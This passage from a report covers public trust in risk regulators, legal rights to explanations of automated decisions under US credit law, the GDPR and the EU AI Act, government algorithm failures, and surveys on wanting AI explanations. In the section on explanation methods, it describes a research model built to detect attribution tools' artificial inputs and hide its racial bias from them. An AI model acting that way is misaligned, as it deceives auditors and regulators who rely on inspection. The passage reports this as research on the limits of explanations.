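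The government sponsored a national debate, *GM Nation?*, in the summer of 2003. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM crops. Over half of respondents never wanted such crops grown in Britain. Because these participants had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the subject, who met in small groups, spent two weeks learning more about it and met again. They recognised some benefits, but many became more worried about the risks. The organisers concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject, which is close to the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

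In a separate survey of about 1,360 people, around 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% took neither side. The open meetings had therefore overstated how hostile the country was, although opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one.

Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* links the debate to a wider change in which people had become more inclined to question official judgements rather than defer to them. In March 2004 the government decided to let farmers grow one type of GM maize under strict conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic.

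### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993 Paul Slovic, a psychologist who had helped map hazards by dread and unfamiliarity, proposed the *asymmetry principle*, the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He thought this was partly because an accident is a definite event that everyone can notice, whereas a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely is not news. He also thought that people give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable.

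Slovic and his colleagues tested this on 103 students. They described 45 imaginary news events at a nuclear power plant in the students' community and asked how much each would raise or lower the students' trust in the plant's managers. The students rated each event as if it were the only one, according to the data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998).

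Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a seven-point scale, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust most. Creating a local board with the power to close the plant raised it most, and by much more than five years without any problems did. These students, at least, seem to have valued a means of control more than a good safety record.

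The averages depend on which events the researchers chose. They may have compared serious failures, such as falsifying records, with ordinary competence, such as keeping good records. The students also predicted how their trust would change, and their predictions may differ from how people react to real news.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, separated single events, such as an accident, from general policies, such as careful staff training. They expected policies to affect trust more because a policy applies on many occasions. The table gives the average change in trust for Slovic's data and for a smaller follow-up they designed.

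| News about a nuclear plant | Slovic's data (−7 to +7) | Follow-up (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good event | +2.50 | +0.83 |
| Bad event | −5.10 | −1.55 |
| Good policy | +3.64 | +1.69 |
| Bad policy | −4.35 | −1.68 |

In both studies, a bad event had about twice the effect on trust of a good one. The difference between bad and good policies was much smaller in Slovic's data and disappeared in the follow-up. A regulator that wants to earn trust would therefore do better to announce a lasting change in how it works than to publicise one success.

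The asymmetry also depends on what people already think. White and Eiser gave participants six good and six bad pieces of news, attributed to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but less for the pharmaceutical industry. Work on food additives gave a similar result. Bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them, and good news about vitamins outweighed bad news.

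*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reported two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply. In both, people who distrusted the industry reported less trust than other respondents after good news as well as bad. In the nuclear survey, they also viewed the good news less favourably and found the bad news more informative. A distrusted organisation can therefore get little credit for doing something right.

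That left two explanations for Slovic's result. Bad news might be more powerful in general, or his students might have disliked nuclear power and believed whatever fitted that opinion. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested both in a 2004 study of 396 people in Britain, who judged good and bad news about the regulation of GM food. Overall, bad news had more effect, as Slovic would have predicted. But firm supporters and firm opponents both interpreted the news to fit what they already believed. Bad news still had more effect than good news among people who had not taken a side.

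The asymmetry principle seems to hold mainly for people who are undecided or already hostile. This limits the principle considerably, but many people are undecided about a new technology, so a government should probably expect to lose more trust from early failures than it gains from early successes.

Real accidents change opinion less than the principle might suggest. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 km from a British nuclear plant shortly before Chernobyl, and contacted them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's views before the accident were still a good predictor of their views after it.

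### Mistakes that raise trust

Eiser and White also asked which mistakes damage trust. In one experiment, 64 people rated eight events at a nuclear plant on a scale from −3 to +3. In these events, managers correctly recognised a danger, correctly decided that there was none, missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Each outcome had two versions, one where the managers were open about it and one where they were not.

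Openness made a large difference. Trust rose by 0.22 on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It also rose by 0.37 on average when managers had assumed danger, rightly or wrongly, and fell when they had assumed safety. (The paper prints that fall as −1.96, but its other averages imply about −0.95.) Whether the managers were right made no significant difference overall.

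This surprising result came mostly from false alarms. Trust rose more when managers shut the plant down, warned the neighbours and then admitted that a warning system had been faulty than when they openly dealt with a real danger. Trust fell badly only when managers missed a danger and then concealed it. The loss was much smaller when they admitted missing it, even though the example involved a toxic leak.

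The BSE case resembles the most damaging combination. Officials assumed safety, people died, and the public later learned that the government had not told them how the assessment had changed. The comparison is loose, because participants read only a sentence about each event and nobody they knew had been hurt. They also saw only one false alarm from each manager, and people would presumably tire of a regulator that raised ten false alarms.

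*The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) later combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Across the seven studies, trust was related to all three judgements: whether managers can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, whether they assume danger when unsure, and whether they are open with the public. The link between trust and the ability to tell safe from dangerous suggests that being right does matter, even though one experiment with 64 people did not detect this effect.

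### Trust where people know little

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked when trust matters most. They had 91 university students rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities responsible. Students' trust correlated strongly with seeing less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well.

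This makes sense because someone who cycles to work every day can judge the danger from experience, without asking whether the transport ministry is honest. Few people have such experience of a food additive, so they have to rely on their opinion of the regulator. But with 91 students, the study could easily miss correlations weaker than about 0.2, so trust may still matter a little for familiar hazards.

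This reliance on trust should probably increase when a technology is opaque. Someone worried about a food additive can, with effort, read the studies and depend less on the regulator. Nobody can yet judge whether a frontier AI model is safe by studying how it works, and most people who relied on test results instead would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

However, Siegrist and Cvetkovich measured how much students thought they knew, and people can feel knowledgeable about something that nobody understands. A person who uses a chatbot every day may judge its risks from experience, like the cyclist, and pay little attention to who regulates it. How good that judgement is depends on whether a daily user would notice the dangers.

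Another possible explanation for the correlations is that students who knew almost nothing about a hazard answered all the questions based on a vague good or bad feeling about it. Trust and perceived risk would then be strongly related even if neither affected the other.

### Whether trust causes acceptance

Governments often assume that if people trusted regulators more, they would see less risk in a technology and accept it more readily. Researchers call this the *causal chain* account. In the *associationist* account, people start with a general attitude to the technology, which shapes both how risky they think it is and how much they trust its regulators. A more trustworthy regulator could change minds about GM food if the causal chain account is right, but under the associationist account, people who dislike GM food will distrust almost anyone who approves it.

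The two accounts predict different patterns in the same survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance of GM food has a correlation of 0.5 with trust in regulators and −0.7 with perceived risk, and that trust has a correlation of −0.35 with perceived risk. If trust affects acceptance only by lowering perceived risk, as in the causal chain account, the correlation between trust and acceptance should be −0.35 × −0.7, or about 0.25. The correlation in this example is about twice as high, so the causal chain account does not fit the data.

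If acceptance of GM food shapes people's answers about both trust and perceived risk, the correlation between those two answers should be 0.5 × −0.7, or −0.35. That is the correlation in the invented survey, so the associationist account fits. On this account, among people who accept GM food to the same degree, those with more trust would see no less risk than the others.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on what the British public thought of GM food. They concluded that trust was more an expression of how acceptable people found GM food than a cause of that acceptance. A general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much, but not all, of the connection between trust, risk, benefit and acceptance.

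Their study is good evidence that trust does not work mainly by lowering perceived risk, but weaker evidence about whether trust or acceptance comes first. If trust shaped people's overall acceptance, and acceptance then shaped how much risk they saw, the correlations in the invented example would be the same. One-time surveys cannot distinguish that sequence from the associationist one.

Surveying the same people twice can help show whether trust shapes perceived risk and benefit or the reverse. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed 790 people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and again just after it. Trust and acceptance both fell. People's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards, and at both times those with more trust saw less risk and more benefit. But the researchers assumed in their model that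 trust influences perceived risk and benefit, and they did not test it against the reverse, so the question remained open.

The history of GM food suggests that each account is partly right. The tomato purée went on selling well for about two years after the BSE announcement in March 1996, until there was alarming news about GM food itself. This suggests that losing trust in the government was not enough to turn people against GM food. But when that news came, people who no longer believed official assurances about beef had little reason to believe the ones about GM potatoes and soya.

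## Legal rights to an explanation of automated decisions, 1974 to 2026

People turned down by a lender cannot opt out of the decision the way shoppers who distrusted officials could avoid GM food. Since the 1970s, American and then European lawmakers have given people in this position a right to ask why. Most of these laws require reasons for a decision but not an explanation of how the software produced it, so a lender may be able to comply without fully understanding its own software.

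### Credit refusals in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, notices stating these reasons are meant to make lending decisions more transparent and protect applicants against discrimination. A lender that must write down its reasons will find it harder to refuse credit for an illegal one, and applicants can correct mistakes they find.

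The reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be "specific" and include the principal ones, according to a federal notice that Justia (2024) reproduces. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. But Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of employment" is a sufficient reason.

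With an old-fashioned scorecard, which awards points for each answer on the form, a lender can find its reasons for refusing an applicant by arithmetic. In one method described in the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. If those people averaged 30 points for payment history and 20 for income, and the applicant got 12 and 17, payment history comes first. The commentary also allows lenders to use the average for everyone who applied.

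Many machine-learning models do not award separate points for each factor. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders still owed specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify any. A lender that did not understand its own methods could not use that as a defence.

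The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's general policy is to reissue lawful guidance only if it was necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal was therefore not a finding that the circular misread the law. The Act still requires lenders to give reasons, and Regulation B still included the sample refusal notices in August 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Appendix C to Part 1002*). Lenders still cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons, although they can presumably expect less pressure from the bureau.

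Amodei's claim that the duty to give reasons keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending is somewhat too strong. Some American lenders use machine-learning models and generate the reasons with separate software.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers far more than credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

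Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create one. Their colleagues Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not. They pointed out that the words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which guides judges but is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the words in the binding text, but the negotiators left them out.

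Wachter and her co-authors also distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a company can do before it has decided anything, and explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. They thought Article 15 required only the general explanation. On their reading, a company could tell a rejected applicant that it considers income and debts without saying which of them led to the rejection.

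Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if people can do something with it, such as contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it. Wachter and her co-authors gave the better account of how the negotiators arrived at the text, but Selbst and Powles better explained its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has since moved most of the way towards Selbst and Powles's view, in two cases about credit scores.

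### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

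The other case concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its calculations were a trade secret. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their information if access would endanger a business secret, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

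In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not satisfy this duty, because she could not understand it, and neither would a list of every step in the calculation. The judges suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. They also ruled that a company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, and that a country cannot rule out access in advance.

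The Viennese court that referred the case had also raised the harder problem of how a customer could check the explanation. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) lists among the issues whether the information was accurate and consistent with the rating. A company could give a customer a clear and plausible account that does not match what its software did, and she would have no way to tell. A regulator with access to the confidential details might be able to tell, if it has staff who can understand them.

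### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation in so many words. Under European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. (The Act puts separate duties on the makers of the largest models.)

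Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output, but narrower in that it covers only "high-risk" uses listed in the Act. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), these include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

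The man with the paracetamol overdose might not benefit from Article 86. For private health insurance, the list mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling, so his insurer could probably refuse to pay his hospital bill without owing him an explanation under the article. To get one, he would have to rely on the GDPR or insurance law.

It is hard to say when Article 86 starts to apply. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026 in a manual for consumers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. The Parliament and the member states adopted the change in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

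The amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules for classifying these uses as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so people have formally had the right since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Nobody can probably use Article 86 before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

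The EU's AI Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced a scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to explain the model's decisions under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply whether or not their design changes, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), their providers and users have until August 2030.

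The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. Article 22 and the court's rulings stand until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

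### Two explanations of one refused loan

Suppose Maya applies for a loan. She earns £20,000 a year and owes £8,000. The lender's model gives her a score of 60, and she needs 70. Nobody at the lender knows how the model works, but the staff can enter altered applications and see how the scores change.

| Application | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | £20,000 | £8,000 | 60 |
| Maya with lower debts | £20,000 | £6,000 | 70 |
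| Maya with a higher income | £26,700 | £8,000 | 70 |
| Average approved customer | £40,000 | £2,000 | 95 |
| Average customer with Maya's income | £20,000 | £2,000 | 90 |
| Average customer with Maya's debts | £40,000 | £8,000 | 80 |

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs, usually as small as possible, that would have reversed the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed it in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell, as an explanation companies could offer without revealing how their models work. Maya would have got the loan if she had owed £6,000, or if she had earned about £26,700. The lender has to choose which of these to tell her. The first is probably more useful, since most people can repay £2,000 more easily than they can get a 33% raise.

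A *feature-attribution explanation* shows how much each input raised or lowered a score. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The lender chooses to compare Maya with its average approved customer, who scores 95. Maya scores 35 points less, and the lender wants to know how many of those points are due to her income and how many to her debts.

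To find out, the staff turn the average customer into Maya one step at a time. If they change the income first, the score falls by 5, from 95 to 90. Changing the debts then takes off another 30. If they change the debts first, the score falls by 15, from 95 to 80, and the income then takes off 20. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the method takes the average:

- income: (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points
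- debts: (30 + 15) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points

The two add up to 35, and the lender tells Maya that her debts were the main reason.

In this example, the model divides debts by income, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. Maya's debts are 0.4 of her income, so she scores 60. She would pass if they were 0.3 of her income. Both explanations are correct but leave out this ratio, which can mislead her. If she pays her debts down to £6,000 but her income falls to £15,000 in the meantime, she will score 60 again, even though she did what the counterfactual explanation suggested.

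The attribution depends on the comparison, so it is less reliable than it looks. Suppose the lender used its average *applicant* instead, who also earns £40,000 but owes £6,000 and scores 85. The same calculation now attributes 17.5 points of Maya's shortfall to her income and only 7.5 to her debts. The main reason has changed, even though the model and the application are the same. Both comparisons are reasonable, so the lender could give either answer without cheating.

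Regulation B's sample reasons include "excessive obligations in relation to income", which describes this model exactly. A lender who knew how the model worked would give that reason, but one who had only the attribution would probably list debts and income separately.

These methods can fail in worse ways on real models, which may have hundreds of inputs. Attribution software often tests a model on artificial records, some of which don't resemble any real person's. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that could usually tell artificial records from real ones. It judged real criminal defendants by race but switched to an irrelevant input whenever it detected an artificial record, and two popular attribution tools often attributed its decisions to the irrelevant input. The researchers designed the model to deceive, so their experiment isn't evidence that lenders do this, but it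 shows that a regulator cannot treat an attribution from a company it suspects as proof of what the company's model does.

Explanations can also be unreliable when a model was not designed to mislead. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for many kinds of model, using Shapley values and similar methods to answer simple questions about the model's behavior, such as whether raising an input would raise the score, can be no better than guessing.

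The judges in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling wanted the company to explain the principles it had actually applied, yet they suggested a counterfactual explanation, which can be accurate about one applicant without revealing those principles. That may be good enough for Maya, who mostly needs to know whether the lender used a wrong figure and what she could change. A regulator checking for discrimination needs to know what the model does with thousands of applications, so neither explanation of Maya's refusal helps much.

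### Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and the 2020 exam grades

Governments have used automated systems to make decisions about far more people than a typical lender does. In three of the best-known failures, the people affected either could not find out what had happened to them or were furious when they did. But only one of the three involved a model that was hard to understand.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in full in 2016, was used to identify people who had received too much in welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half, the averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so had cheated. To disprove the debt, people had to find payslips that were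 sometimes years old.

The calculation can be explained in one sentence, and anyone who received a demand could have followed it, but many never learned that their debt was based on it. The government had a more serious problem to hide, because departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the proposal put to cabinet had left out the need to change the law, and that officials had later misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By the time of the report, the government had conceded in court that such a debt was unlawful. It had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people.

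Robodebt was opaque because of the officials' conduct. Publishing the legal advice might well have prevented the scheme. Better software for explaining models would not have, because nothing in the calculation was hidden.

The Dutch case involved both opacity and secrecy. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past claims to pick out childcare benefit claims for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked a claim were not told why it had received a high risk score. The model, or at least the way the authority had set it up, was opaque to them. The authority also withheld information from parents, who got pages of blacked-out text when they asked for their files.

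However, families were ruined mostly because officials then treated small paperwork mistakes as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. For years the courts allowed this. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

A feature-attribution explanation could have helped by showing officials how much nationality was adding to the scores. But the model's developers already knew it used nationality, and a plain list of the inputs would have exposed the problem without special software. Neither the explanation nor the list would have changed the repayment rule. Officials also found cases through ordinary fraud investigations, so some families ended up with ruinous debts even though the model had never selected them.

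When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce A-level grades another way. It asked teachers to rank their pupils in each subject and gave out grades based mainly on the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for that year's pupils' previous results. Without that adjustment, if a school usually got 10% As and 30% Bs, the top two pupils in a class of 20 would get an A and the next six would get a B. The pupil in third place could not get an A however good she was. For very small classes, Ofqual used teachers' predicted grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more of these classes.

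On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested in the streets, and four days later the government let them have their teachers' grades if these were higher. Ofqual's method had kept grades in line with earlier years, as ministers had asked. After the government dropped it, the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019.

Before results day, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts, but the experts would not sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted. Ofqual did publish its method on results day, in a report of more than 300 pages. Most pupils can't have read it, but they understood the main idea well enough to object to it. A good pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done in the exam.

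The GDPR, which still applied in Britain, might not have helped. Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, since teachers and exam board staff had taken part. A right like Article 86 might overcome that objection, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system, but it is unclear whether Ofqual's formula would count as AI.

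## Experiments on whether people want explanations, 2018 to 2026

Lawmakers who created a right to an explanation assumed that people wanted one. Most people do want an explanation when it involves no trade-off. When an explainable system would make more mistakes, their answers depend on what the system is for and which alternatives the researchers offer. Explanations also tend to raise trust in automated decisions, sometimes even when they contain no useful information.

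### Explanation with and without a cost

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The paper calls an AI "explainable" if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. That could mean reasons for a decision or a simple account of the mechanism, and participants could not ask for one without the other.

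In the first three studies, people read about 20 real uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each should be explainable, even if it was accurate. The average was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one, where 3 meant "moderately important". Ratings varied a lot between uses. In the first study, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a person.

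Parole and photographs differ in many ways, so the researchers next varied two features separately. They showed 84 people four versions of each of five uses: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving spare seats to standby passengers. The stakes were either high or low, and resources were either plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the rated importance of explanation by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average), and scarcity raised it by 0.19. Both effects were modest. With a difference of 0.33, a random high-stakes rating would be higher than a random low-stakes one about 59% of the time.

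In the fifth study, people rated AI models that were correct between 60% and 90% of the time. They wanted explanations only slightly less from the more accurate models.

Participants in these five studies did not have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The last two studies asked people to trade one against the other on a slider, which ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the reverse. On average, people chose the accurate side, both in a study of 112 people and in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. They leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explanations more.

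The overall lean was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a good many people probably preferred the explainable side. The effects of stakes and scarcity were smaller still. Nussberger and colleagues put them at 0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations in the first slider study and at 0.06 and 0.03 in the larger one, where the confidence interval for scarcity includes zero. (Their regression estimates imply effects two to four times as large, which would still be modest.)

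The slider also favoured accuracy, because a perfectly accurate AI that nobody can explain would be very useful, whereas one that is never right is useless however well anyone can explain it. The researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may also have biased the answers. The average was therefore surprisingly close to the middle. Taken literally, that position means giving up almost half of an AI's accuracy to get an explanation. Few people can have meant that, so the slider shows which way people lean but not how many extra mistakes they would accept.

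### Two citizens' juries

A choice between specific systems is easier to interpret. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing what they had heard. The jurors then voted on which of three systems they would want for each of four uses.

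| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, most jurors thought patients mainly needed the right answer. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors who wanted explanations in the other two cases said people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and others could use them to find and correct bias. The result for recruitment is the least certain, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three.

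High stakes cannot explain this pattern, since a criminal justice decision may change someone's life as much as a diagnosis does. Whether a person can act on the explanation seems to matter more. A stroke patient can do little with the reasons for a diagnosis, but a rejected applicant may be able to correct a mistake or get a qualification. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of research on public attitudes, lists this among the things people consider, along with how serious the consequences are, whether there will be another chance, and whether the decision is mechanical or a matter of judgement. Accuracy is also harder to define for judgements. Doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had a stroke, but an employer never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

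The juries' results conflict less with those of the slider studies than they first seem to. Nussberger and colleagues did not include parole, the use for which people most wanted an explainable AI, among the five uses in the slider studies. Including it might have moved the average closer to the middle.

Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, and the organisers chose the accuracy levels to give them clear choices, not to match real systems. But the jurors' earlier views on automated decisions resembled the public's, and a much larger survey suggests a similar difference between healthcare and other uses. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 41% of people were concerned about transparency when AI assesses cancer risk from a scan, compared with 54% when it assesses loan applicants or welfare claims.

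### When people can reject the AI

That survey and an earlier one by the same institutes seem to contradict the slider studies outright. In the first, described in Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), the most common answer, chosen by 31%, was that humans should make the decisions and be able to explain them. By late 2024 the figure was 37%, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, from the organisation that carried out the 2024 survey, gives 31% for that year as well, perhaps repeating the earlier figure.)

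Most of the conflict comes from the options people were given. Neither the slider nor the jurors' ballot let them say that they did not want an AI to decide at all. The survey did let them say this. Its introduction stated that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, and that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. It did not state how many more mistakes humans would make. People who chose human decisions therefore did not necessarily value explanation above accuracy, and may just have wanted a person in charge.

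In 2024, 62% of respondents said that an explanation should always accompany a decision. This figure seems to include the 37% who wanted humans to decide. If so, only about a quarter of respondents wanted to let an AI decide as long as it always gave an explanation. People under 35 most often chose the milder answer that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy, while people over 55 most often wanted humans to decide.

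The survey also asked about decisions in general, so someone answering it may have been thinking of a loan or a benefit claim, whereas the jurors who favoured accuracy had a stroke or a kidney transplant in mind. If the jurors had voted only once, on "AI decisions", their answer would have depended on which of the four uses they thought of first.

What people want to know also depends on how the technology is used. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, commissioned focus groups with 41 people in March 2022 and reported the findings in *AI Governance* (2022). When an AI screens job applicants, participants wanted to know the criteria in advance and to get detailed personal feedback if they failed. With a mental health chatbot, they wanted to know that it was not human, that they could reach a person at any point, who had helped to design it and how thoroughly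 it had been tested. They cared less about how it arrived at its replies. In terms of the paracetamol example, participants wanted reasons for hiring decisions, but for the chatbot they wanted performance evidence and someone to turn to.

### How well people understand human decisions

Some critics say people who demand explanations from AI apply a double standard. A recruiter may reject an applicant on a hunch, and a radiologist may be unable to describe how she recognised a tumour, yet few people object to this lack of explanation.

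Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, argue that people think they understand how other humans make decisions, but discover that they do not when they try to explain it. In each of three experiments, about 400 people considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job. Half rated their understanding of the decision process from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half had to explain the process in detail before rating it.

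| Decision | Human: rated at once | Human: rated after explaining | Algorithm: rated at once | Algorithm: rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Which applicants to hire | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding immediately scored it 1.4 points higher for the judge than for the algorithm. Among those who had first tried to explain the decision, the gap was 0.2. The result was similar for the radiologist, but for the recruiter a gap of 0.8 remained.

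The illusion seems to arise because people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that a judge does much the same. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. When participants tried to explain a judge's decision, their claimed understanding fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. What they had been told made no significant difference to the illusion about an algorithm. In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist had a much smaller illusion about radiologists.

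In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people had the same illusion of understanding about doctors, and that it made them more reluctant to use medical algorithms. In experiments described in a conference poster on the research (Cadario, 2020), people saw a short visual explanation of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole for cancer. In one experiment, the explanation almost closed the gap between doctor and algorithm, both in how well people thought they understood the process and in how willing they were to use the service. In a second, it cut the gap in willingness from 1.08 points to 0.58, so people must have had other reasons for preferring a doctor.

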